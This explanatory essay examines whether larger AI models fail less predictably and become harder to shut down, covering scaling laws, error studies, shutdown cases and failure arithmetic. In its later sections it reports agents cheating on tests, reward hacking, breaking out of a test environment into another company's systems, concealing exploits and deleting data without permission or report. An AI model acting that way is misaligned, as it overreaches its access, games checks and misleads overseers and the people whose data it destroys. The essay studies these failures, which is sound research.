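# Do larger AI systems fail in less foreseeable ways, and do they become harder to shut off once deployed?

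## The argument and the meaning of its terms

A handful of developers train the largest AI models, and many thousands of firms use them for part of their daily work. Suppose one model sorts claims for an insurer, drafts discharge letters for a group of hospitals and writes code for several software companies. After some months, a clerk at the insurer notices that the model drops a line from any claim written in two languages, a fault nobody had tested for. The developer could switch the model off within minutes, but that would also stop the letters and the code at hospitals and software companies that have noticed nothing wrong. If the developer leaves it on, the model will keep dropping lines from claims while engineers look for the cause.

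The argument about very large AI systems has two parts. The first is that their failures become harder to anticipate as the systems grow. The second is that shutting them off becomes slower, more disruptive or less complete as they spread and other activities come to rely on them. If both are true, people will most need to stop a system when stopping it has become hard. How convincing this sounds depends a good deal on what the speaker means by "grow", "failure" and "shut off".

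### Learned systems

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules that programmers wrote. Today's language models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start random. Developers feed the network text and have it guess each next word, and an automatic procedure shifts every parameter slightly in whatever direction would have improved the guess. Repeating this an enormous number of times produces parameters that work. No single parameter corresponds to a rule such as "ask before deleting a file", so nobody can look up what the system will do in a new situation the way a programmer can with ordinary code.

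Researchers can study the mechanisms inside a network, and they have identified some, but they have no full account of any large model. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on what makes systems hard to shut down, judged that methods at the time of writing could not even detect whether a network had goals, let alone which ones. The alternative is to run the system and watch what it does, but the essay also points out that this can never yield a general guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are 100,000 to the power of 1,000 possible prompts that are 1,000 pieces long, which is a 1 followed by 5,000 zeros, and any set of tests covers almost none of them. Behaviour carries over from tested inputs to untested ones fairly well, or nobody could use these systems, but people find out how far it carries over by experience.

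### What "scale" can mean

Model scale is the number of parameters in a model and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. Deployment scale is how much people use the system, counted in users, tasks and running copies. Integration is how far other systems, organisations and people are connected to the system and rely on it.

These tend to rise together, since a more capable model attracts more customers, but one can be high while another is low. A laboratory may train its largest model and not release it. A chatbot that a hundred million people ask for recipes has great deployment scale but little integration, because losing it for a day would only be a nuisance. A small program that sets the output of power stations for a single grid operator has one customer and very deep integration. Integration can also last a long time. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a policy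 brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, note that airlines, stock exchanges and US federal agencies still depend on COBOL, a programming language from 1960. They thought the machine learning models of 2020 could likewise remain in use for decades. COBOL programs don't learn and are small by today's standards, so people can come to rely on a system that is neither large nor able to learn.

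Wider deployment can also overload a service, even if the model behind it has not grown. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes a count by the network-testing firm Ookla of days on which US users' problem reports about a service exceeded ten times its median. Across four major AI apps, Ookla found six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. The article attributes the rise to business adoption and heavier workloads. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, so the figure may reflect one company's trouble handling growth more than a general trend.

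### Failure modes, foreseen and unforeseen

The term "failure mode" comes from engineering. In a failure mode and effects analysis, a team goes through a design part by part, lists the ways each part could fail, and works out what each failure would cause and how someone would notice it. A failure mode is a distinct way of going wrong, so if the insurer's model garbles ten thousand bilingual claims, those are ten thousand instances of one failure mode.

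The procedure suits a valve, which can stick open, stick shut or leak. It suits a learned system less well, because the system has no parts with separate jobs that a team could check one by one. Arnold and Toner instead sort failures into three broad classes. In failures of robustness, unusual inputs make a system malfunction. In failures of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer intended. In failures of assurance, nobody can adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

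An unforeseen failure is one of a kind that nobody had identified before it occurred. Whether a failure qualifies depends on how narrowly the kinds are defined. Engineers foresaw nearly every failure long ago if "malfunctions on unusual input" counts as a kind, but almost none if the kinds are as narrow as "drops a line from bilingual claims". A sensible definition falls between these and is specific enough that someone could have written a test for the failure or prepared a response.

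"Unforeseen" is also a weaker term than "unforeseeable". A failure is unforeseeable if no test or analysis available at the time would have revealed it. Arnold and Toner imagine a phone app for detecting skin cancer that its developer trains and tests mainly on data from northern Europe. The app misses cancers on dark skin, and hundreds of people die before health researchers notice the pattern. Nobody in the story foresaw this failure, but a trial on a more varied group of patients would have revealed it. The argument about large systems requires only that failures be unforeseen. Showing that nobody could have foreseen them would be very difficult.

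Many serious AI failures are foreseeable and occur in systems that can still be shut off. In July 2026 developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted files and entire databases without permission. According to the OECD's incident record, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), OpenAI had warned of potential risks beforehand. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, and it endorsed harmful ideas. Information Matters' *Ship It, Then Apologize* (2026) attributes this to the fact that telling people what they wanted to hear had scored well on measures of engagement. OpenAI withdrew the update for everyone. Researchers had described sycophancy in language models well before then, but OpenAI missed it in this update. Incidents like these are evidence of poor testing or accepted risk, and they lend little support to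 the claim that large models fail in ways nobody has thought of.

### Shutdown and withdrawal

Shutdown means stopping a system's operation, whether for a moment, for one use or for good. Withdrawal is narrower. It means taking a system out of use for good, which includes replacing the work it did.

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and the company responded by disabling both models for every customer. By the next evening, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) had reported that access was off. Anthropic described a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", so having many users did not prevent a quick shutdown.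 Its older models stayed available, which must have reduced the disruption. The shutdown was temporary. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a set of US organisations had Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on 1 July that Fable 5 was available worldwide again.

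OpenAI, by contrast, retired GPT-4o permanently in February 2026. A second incident record, the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), connects the decision with eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. According to the record, users had also become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Another model can take over drafting emails, but it is much less clear what can replace a companion. Even a firm that can get through a two-week pause with a backlog and some overtime has to find another way of doing the work after a permanent withdrawal.

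### The argument step by step

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Failures become harder to anticipate as learned systems grow.
2. So some serious failures will first appear after deployment.
3. Deployment spreads copies of a system and builds reliance on it, which makes shutdown slower, costlier or less complete.
4. So the need to stop a system tends to arise when stopping it has become hard.

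"Grow" in the opening premise refers to model scale, while the premise about reliance concerns how widely a system is deployed and how deeply it is integrated. These premises don't imply that a model with more parameters is harder to shut off.

Late failures do not depend on the premise about growth, either. Arnold and Toner argue that even the most rigorous testing cannot anticipate every way a system might misinterpret its instructions, and that wide use under varied conditions is bound to bring out the rarest malfunctions. The premise about growth adds that the surprises get worse with each larger model. *More Is Different for AI*, the introduction to a series of blog posts on future machine learning, predicts that some important failure modes will be absent from every existing system and may arrive too quickly for anyone to wait and see. It also says that well-chosen experiments on current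 systems can reveal a lot about later ones, so even a proponent of the premise allows for a fair amount of foresight, though determining how much requires evidence on model size.

A system can fail in a surprising way and still be easy to stop. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, and within hours people on the internet had manipulated it into producing offensive messages. Microsoft was not ready for the attack, but nobody's work depended on Tay, and the company shut it down the same day. COBOL, by contrast, is very hard to remove, even though programmers have known its faults for decades. Surprise and difficulty of stopping are separate properties, so the argument has to give a reason why they would occur together.

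Unforeseen failures and difficulty shutting a system off coincide mostly because of timing. People discover an unforeseen failure late, after the system has spread and its users have let their old ways of working lapse, and they are unprepared for it. If a firm has foreseen a failure, it can set an alarm, decide who has the authority to shut the system off, and keep a fallback ready, meaning another way of doing the work while the system is off. Otherwise, staff have to work all this out while the damage continues. The conclusion is much weaker if the failure is discovered early or the firm has a fallback. A wholly unforeseen failure may still be easy to stop if it shows up in the first week, among a few hundred users, or if it shows up after ten years but the firm has a fallback that works whatever the cause.

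### Turing and Wiener

Both halves of the argument are older than learned systems of any size. The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) said in *Can digital computers think?*, a BBC radio talk, that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He mentioned the off switch only as a concession in a passage about wounded pride, and did not discuss whether it would work. In another lecture from about the same time, Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads that lecture as satire with a serious purpose.

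Turing was more definite about foresight. *Can Digital Computers Think?* argues that a person can give a machine orders without knowing what will result, just as a person can plant a seed without understanding germination. Max Newman, Turing's colleague at Manchester, had made a similar point in the same radio series a week earlier. He observed that programs of moderate length could produce operations so complex that their author could not predict the course of the calculation (Jones, 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*). Newman was talking about handwritten programs, so learning is only one source of unpredictability.

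In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener connected foreseeing what a machine will do with knowing when to shut it off. His example was checkers programs that adjusted their strategy by reviewing past games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the person who had programmed them, with tactics that might be "quite unforeseen". Wiener warned that when a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no signals about his body's position. The operator likewise has a working switch but lacks the information he needs to know when to use it.

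Speed matters less than Wiener's phrasing suggests. In another of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner has ample time to switch the factory off, but the loss builds up faster than the owner learns of it.

Nobody relies on the machines in Wiener's examples; the bottle factory could have closed for a week without anyone suffering. *Can't we just unplug it?* adds dependence, listing it with speed and late perception among the properties that make a system hard to unplug. The essay also questions who the "we" in its title is, since people who depend on a system have reason to oppose its removal. It treats this separately from whether a system might itself have a motive to avoid shutdown. The four-step argument does not require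 such a motive.

Critics of the argument have two main replies. One is that engineers can keep a system stoppable, however many people rely on it, by building in limits, tested off switches and fallbacks. The other is that gradual deployment reveals failures while the system can still be stopped with little disruption. Gradual deployment means releasing a system in stages and widening its use only when the previous stage has gone well.

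## Whether failures become harder to predict as models grow

The argument starts from the premise that failures become harder to anticipate as learned systems grow. This could mean at least four things: larger models might fail more often, fail less often but do more damage each time, fail in ways that smaller models never did, or have failures that are harder for people to forecast, whatever their number and kind.

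One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose one model gets a fifth of its questions wrong, and every wrong answer concerns tax law. A firm can avoid those errors by not using the model for tax. Another model gets one question in ten thousand wrong, with no pattern that anyone can find, so the firm can't tell which questions to keep from it. The argument depends on the claim about forecasting or the one about new kinds of failure. But there is far more evidence on error rates, and it is easy to mistake for evidence on the other claims.

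### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Some forecasting is easy. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and developers score it by its loss. This is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69 and a probability of one tenth costs 2.30, so lower is better. Researchers have found that loss falls along a regular curve as model scale rises. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, the curve has roughly this form:

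loss = E + A × N^(−α)

E is the lowest loss any model can reach, and it is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit the constants A and α to measurements. If α were 0.1, doubling the number of parameters would remove about 7% of the loss above E. A developer can fit the curve to small, cheap models and use it to estimate the loss of a large, expensive one before training it.

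Loss is only an average over a great deal of text. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) pointed out that models with predictable loss also have specific abilities and outputs that nobody can predict. It argued that predictable improvement encourages developers to build larger models quickly, while the unpredictable abilities and outputs make it hard to anticipate the consequences of deploying them.

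In the same year, Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of emergent abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On short arithmetic problems, for instance, scores stayed near zero across several model sizes and then rose steeply.

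*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argues that the choice of metric creates most of these jumps. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the test awards a point only if all ten digits are right. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it earns the point with probability p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the score goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%, which looks like a sudden ability on a graph. A test that scores each digit separately shows steady progress.

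This explains many of the jumps and suggests that forecasters should track a measure that awards partial credit. It is less useful to people who rely on the model. A bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters in practice. Forecasters also have to know beforehand which ability to track. Measuring accuracy per digit gives early warning about addition, but not about an ability nobody has thought to test.

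By late 2026 people were arguing about whether a model's loss is a good guide to its ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures and proposed that developers use loss for shared safety standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, answered that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the remark and adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

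The large gains in ability between 2023 and 2025 came mostly from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. Somebody who had watched only OpenAI's loss figures over those years would have expected very little progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training, but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

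### A break in the loss curve

Even the smooth decline in pretraining loss has become less smooth. In an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If loss is measured on the usual natural-log scale, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, fell by about 2% a year before that date and 14% a year after it.

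This does not show that scaling laws no longer hold, because METR plotted loss against release dates, whereas a scaling law relates loss to parameters, data and computing power. Under a power law, if a company multiplies its computing power by the same factor every year, loss falls a little less each year. If loss suddenly starts falling faster, that suggests the company's inputs or methods changed.

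The LessWrong user gw offers an explanation of that sort in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the curve has its shape because a backlog of research took effect together. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but reports that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. A change in how OpenAI's models divide text into pieces might also have distorted the comparison.

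Whatever the cause, anyone who extended the 2022–2025 trend would have expected about a seventh of the improvement that occurred. Scaling laws are most useful to a developer who knows how much computing power and which methods the next model will use. Customers and regulators seldom know either, so a model's loss can surprise them even when its developer could predict it.

### How often larger models are wrong

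Forecasts of loss and ability concern what a model will be able to do, not the errors it will make. The best-known study of those errors, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), compared 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families. The researchers gave the models five kinds of task, including sums of up to 100 digits, anagrams and science questions, and worded each task in 15 different ways. Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, which was the percentage of ordinary people the researchers expected to fail it.

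Larger models that had also been trained on instructions gave more correct answers, but they still made errors on easy questions, which people naturally expect a system that can solve hard problems to get right. No LLaMA model answered 60% of the easiest questions correctly. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and among the easy questions it came close to perfect only in science. In the researchers' example, a user who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers and then fail at "Add 3913 and 92" has no sensible rule for deciding which answers to check.

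Zhou and colleagues also separated wrong answers from evasive ones, such as refusals and irrelevant replies. Early models often evaded questions, while later ones tended to give plausible but wrong answers, which human supervisors frequently overlooked when the questions were difficult. Whether the later models fail more often depends on whether evasions count as failures. Suppose an early model gets 30 questions in 100 right, evades 50 and gets 20 wrong, while a later one gets 60 right, evades 5 and gets 35 wrong. Failures of any kind have fallen from 70 to 40, but wrong answers have risen from 20 to 35. For someone who acts on a model's answers without checking them, a wrong answer is more harmful than an evasion.

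Size alone does not explain this change. The models that evaded less were mostly those that developers had trained further with instructions and human feedback, and developers had an incentive to make them helpful rather than evasive. This training also made models less sensitive to changes in a question's wording. The paper's title mentions both "larger" and "more instructable" models, and how instructable a model is depends on how developers choose to train it.

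The result is also dated. The newest models in the comparison are from 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length before they answer, so the percentages are a poor guide to a system released in 2026. The method is still useful, because a hospital choosing a model today would want to know whether there is any range of easy tasks on which the model makes no errors.

Some errors will remain however large the models get. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. If a doctor's note omits an allergy, no model can take it into account. Adding the missing information raises the ceiling. For matters of taste, such as the best ending for a story, no added information would be enough to resolve all the uncertainty.

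An arithmetic question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a score of 100% is possible and the failures on easy sums did not come from missing information. Missing information is also one of the easier causes of failure to foresee, because someone can examine what the system receives and look for what is missing.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Errors can also be hard to predict because most language models choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether the failures of more capable models come mainly from consistent mistakes or from this inconsistency.

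They used a standard split from statistics. Ask a model the same question many times. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. Then:

error = bias² + variance

The paper defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

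Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A small model answers 102 half the time and 114 the other half. Its average answer is 108, so its bias is 8 and its squared bias is 64. Each answer is 6 away from the average, so the variance is 36. Total error is 100, of which variance makes up 36, so error-incoherence is 0.36. A larger model answers 99 or 107 equally often. Its average answer is 103, its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 16. Its total error is only 25, but its error-incoherence is 0.64. The larger model is more incoherent by this measure, even though its answers are closer to correct and vary less.

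Hägele and colleagues applied the same idea to answers that are not numbers. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to the options. For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software and questions about safety. Unless they noted otherwise, they collected at least 30 answers to each question.

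The clearest finding is that incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, rose as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer answers were considerably more incoherent, although about as many of them were correct. But when the researchers allowed more reasoning, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a sign that an attempt is going badly, not only a cause of incoherence.

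The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on how hard the questions were. The researchers grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models did better in every group. On easy questions, variance shrank quickly, so error-incoherence fell as models grew. On the hardest questions, bias shrank faster than variance, so error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

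A small artificial experiment gave a clearer result. The researchers trained models of several sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models came closer to the lowest point, and as size increased their bias fell much faster than their variance. The paper also reports a survey in which one group of people rated entities as less coherent when another group had ranked them as more intelligent. The survey is weak evidence about AI systems because it collected opinions, including opinions about owls and governments.

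Variance makes a single answer hard to predict, but a firm that knows the error rate can still plan for errors, just as a casino can plan for dice rolls it can't predict individually. The firm can sometimes average the errors away, too. In a test with o4-mini, combining several answers to a question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. Averaging doesn't help once an agent has taken an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

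Inconsistency makes testing less informative. A single run on the right input exposes a mistake that a model always makes, but a mistake that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 74% chance of not appearing in 30 runs. People tend to discover such rare errors only through heavy use.

The results also come from tasks with agreed right answers and sound training targets. Hägele and colleagues expect the opposite pattern when developers have rewarded the wrong thing, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong target more accurately and most of its error would become consistent. Their forecast that future failures will often resemble industrial accidents depends on developers getting the target roughly right.

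### Errors that lead to further errors

One wrong statement can also make the next more likely. A language model generates each word based on what it has already written, so an invented fact early in an answer can affect the rest. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied this using open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The main series was Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, plus five models from the OLMo and Llama families. An automatic checker with web access judged whether each claim in a long factual answer had support.

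The paper opens with the sentence "Bigger language models are less reliable." The table below illustrates this claim with the paper's measurements for Qwen3 on one set of prompts, LongFact++. The last column multiplies the starting rate by the relative rise, and is approximate because the two figures come from different statistical fits.

| Parameters | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | Approximate rate at the end |
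|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

The relative rise in the rate of unsupported claims from the start of an answer to its end is about eleven times as large for the largest model as for the smallest. Part of this difference arises because larger models start from a lower rate. In percentage points, the rise is greatest for the model with 4 billion parameters, at about 23, compared with about 17 for the largest model. The largest model also makes fewer unsupported claims at the end of an answer than the smallest makes at the start. Based on this table, it would be fairer to say that larger models start much better and lose more of their advantage as an answer goes on than to call them less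 reliable.

Errors seem to cluster more in larger models. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Over the same range, the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%. Together, these figures imply that the chance of an unsupported claim after another unsupported one fell from about 80% to about 50%. The larger model therefore follows an unsupported claim with a supported one more often, even though its errors are more clustered. The opening of a long answer is its most accurate part, so a supervisor who checks only the opening will overestimate the accuracy of the whole answer.

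Chakrabarti traces the bunching to moments when a model commits to one of several possible words. The method compares the model's probabilities with those of a stronger model and splits the squared difference into an average part and a variable part, much as *The Hot Mess of AI* splits error. The variable part's share rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. When an intervention reduced the variable part while holding the average part fixed, unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%, which is good evidence that the variation causes some of the later errors. The intervention requires running a stronger model alongside, so it can't readily be used on the strongest models.

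The detection result matters more for predicting failures. Semantic entropy, a common method for catching invented facts, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Its warning score was 28% to 34% lower for follow-on errors than for the first error in a run of errors. The model's uncertainty spikes at the first invented claim and then quickly returns to normal, while its disagreement with the stronger model lasts longer. Monitors that rely on a model's uncertainty may therefore be weakest in the middle of such a run.

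In the same paper, larger models agreed more closely with the stronger model on average, but their disagreements had heavier tails, meaning that a few were extreme compared with the rest. This does not establish that larger models fail less often but more severely. The statistic measures extremes relative to the typical spread, which shrank, so the largest disagreements did not necessarily grow in absolute terms. A disagreement about the next word may also do no harm.

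These results come from English factual prose written by models with at most 32 billion parameters, running without their reasoning mode. Chakrabarti excludes code, dialogue and chains of reasoning. A system that looks up facts and checks its own draft might stop a run of errors early.

### New kinds of failure and the effect of training

None of these experiments tests for kinds of failure that nobody has listed, because researchers must define an error before they can count it. The best-known prediction of such failures is Jacob Steinhardt's series of posts beginning with *More Is Different for AI*. The title comes from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that large collections of simple parts behave in ways one cannot deduce from the parts. Steinhardt can predict unprecedented failures and still have confidence in experiments on current systems, because a future failure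 may be new in its details but belong to a family that researchers can study now.

Cheating by AI agents fits this description well. An agent is a model that takes actions with software tools as well as producing text. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). No model from 2020 could have done this, but the break-in was a form of reward hacking, a problem researchers had long studied in which a system gets a high score without doing the task that the score is supposed to measure.

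Recent tests show no simple link between a model's ability and how often it cheats. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, among the strongest models available, cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash, an older model from Google's cheaper line, was at the other end of the range, at 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

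The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is strong evidence that more capable models don't necessarily misbehave more. It is only weak evidence about the effect of size, because the models come from different companies with different training methods, and companies rarely publish parameter counts for their leading models. The UK's AI Security Institute concluded from its own tests that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, "not just raw capability" (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). Training can also make misbehaviour worse. InternetUA describes an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

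The AI Security Institute's figures show no steady trend across successive GPT versions. Across 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These are minimum estimates because the institute's automatic monitor may miss some instances, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

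The same GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks at a higher rate than any other public model the group had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. It exploited faults in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. The model had looked ordinary in the institute's cybersecurity exercises, so a buyer who had seen only those results would have had little basis for predicting METR's.

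The cheating also interfered with METR's measurement of the model's ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete about half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered none of these estimates reliable. A failure of this kind therefore makes one of the main tools for forecasting the abilities of later models less reliable.

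### Verdicts on the four claims

On the same tasks, larger models generally do not fail more often than smaller ones. Accuracy rose with size in every family that these researchers compared. The successors to the models of 2020–2023 did give more wrong answers, because they evaded fewer questions. People also give harder work to better models, so a user may see as many errors as before even if the model has not become worse.

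None of these experiments measured harm against model size, so they don't settle whether larger models fail less often but do more harm when they fail. That pattern is plausible for agents, since the skill that lets a model repair one company's software also lets it break into another's. The damage would then depend heavily on what access people give the model when they deploy it.

Larger models fail in new ways in the modest sense that each new ability brings new opportunities to go wrong. There is much less support for the stronger claim that these failures are of kinds nobody had described. Researchers had described reward hacking and invented facts well before the striking recent cases. However, knowing the general kind of failure did not let OpenAI predict which company its agents would break into, and such a general warning is of limited use to people writing tests.

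The evidence is mixed on whether failures become harder to predict as models grow, and the argument depends on this claim more than any other. Abilities have been hard to forecast from loss since at least 2022, results from one test transfer poorly to another, and long tasks produce less consistent errors. But much of this evidence shows that prediction has remained difficult. Only the trend on the hardest questions and the clustering of errors suggest that it gets harder as models grow, and both findings come from models far smaller than today's largest. Training methods and task length seem to matter at least as much as the number of parameters. The evidence better supports a weaker premise, that developers still cannot list in advance all the ways a large model will fail and that making models larger has not solved this problem.

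## Why wider use brings out rarer failures

Developers who cannot list a model's failures in advance have to find them by running it. How many they find depends on how many tasks they run, and customers usually run far more than testers do. A model can therefore start to fail in unforeseen ways because more people are using it, even if its parameters never change.

### The arithmetic of exposure

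Suppose a model has a probability p of failing in some particular way on any one task, and that each task is independent of the others. The chance of getting through one task without this failure is 1 − p. The chance of getting through N tasks is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, so:

chance of at least one failure in N tasks = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), where Np is the expected number of failures.

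If a failure occurs once in ten million tasks, a test of one million tasks has an Np of 0.1 and about a 10% chance of revealing it, so the developer would usually release the model without having seen it. If customers then give the model 100 million tasks a day, the failure would occur about ten times a day, and the chance of a first day without it would be about 1 in 22,000.

A run of N tests without a failure still gives some information about the failure rate p. Setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that would leave a 5% chance of such a run. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so this rate is about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. If a surgeon has done 300 operations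 and never cut a bile duct by mistake, the risk could still be as high as 1%.

After a million tests without a failure, developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three per million tasks. At 100 million tasks a day, that still allows up to about 300 failures a day. To rule out an average of more than one a day, they would need 300 million clean tests, equal to three days of worldwide use. The same ratio applies at any scale, so showing with 95% confidence that a failure will occur less than once a month on average takes about three months' worth of use in testing, with no failures. Whether that much testing is worth doing depends on the harm, since ten wrong drug doses a day could kill people, while ten garbled recipes would be a nuisance.

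Heavy use also reveals a failure sooner. A one-in-ten-million failure first appears after about two and a half hours on average at 100 million tasks a day, but after about 27 years at a thousand tasks a day. At the higher rate, the hundredth case follows about ten days after the first, so people have much less time to recognise a pattern and decide what to do.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in deployment. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured a similar effect by repeating the same requests. They gave 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request at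 random, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. Part of the increase may come from drawing answers at random, but the share also kept rising as the researchers drew more answers.

### What testing cannot establish

Engineers met this problem long before language models. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot establish the failure rates required of software for aircraft or nuclear reactors. The usual requirement was a chance of failure between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. A program that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights runs for about 1.1 million years between failures. Testers running ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years, on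 average, for the first failure.

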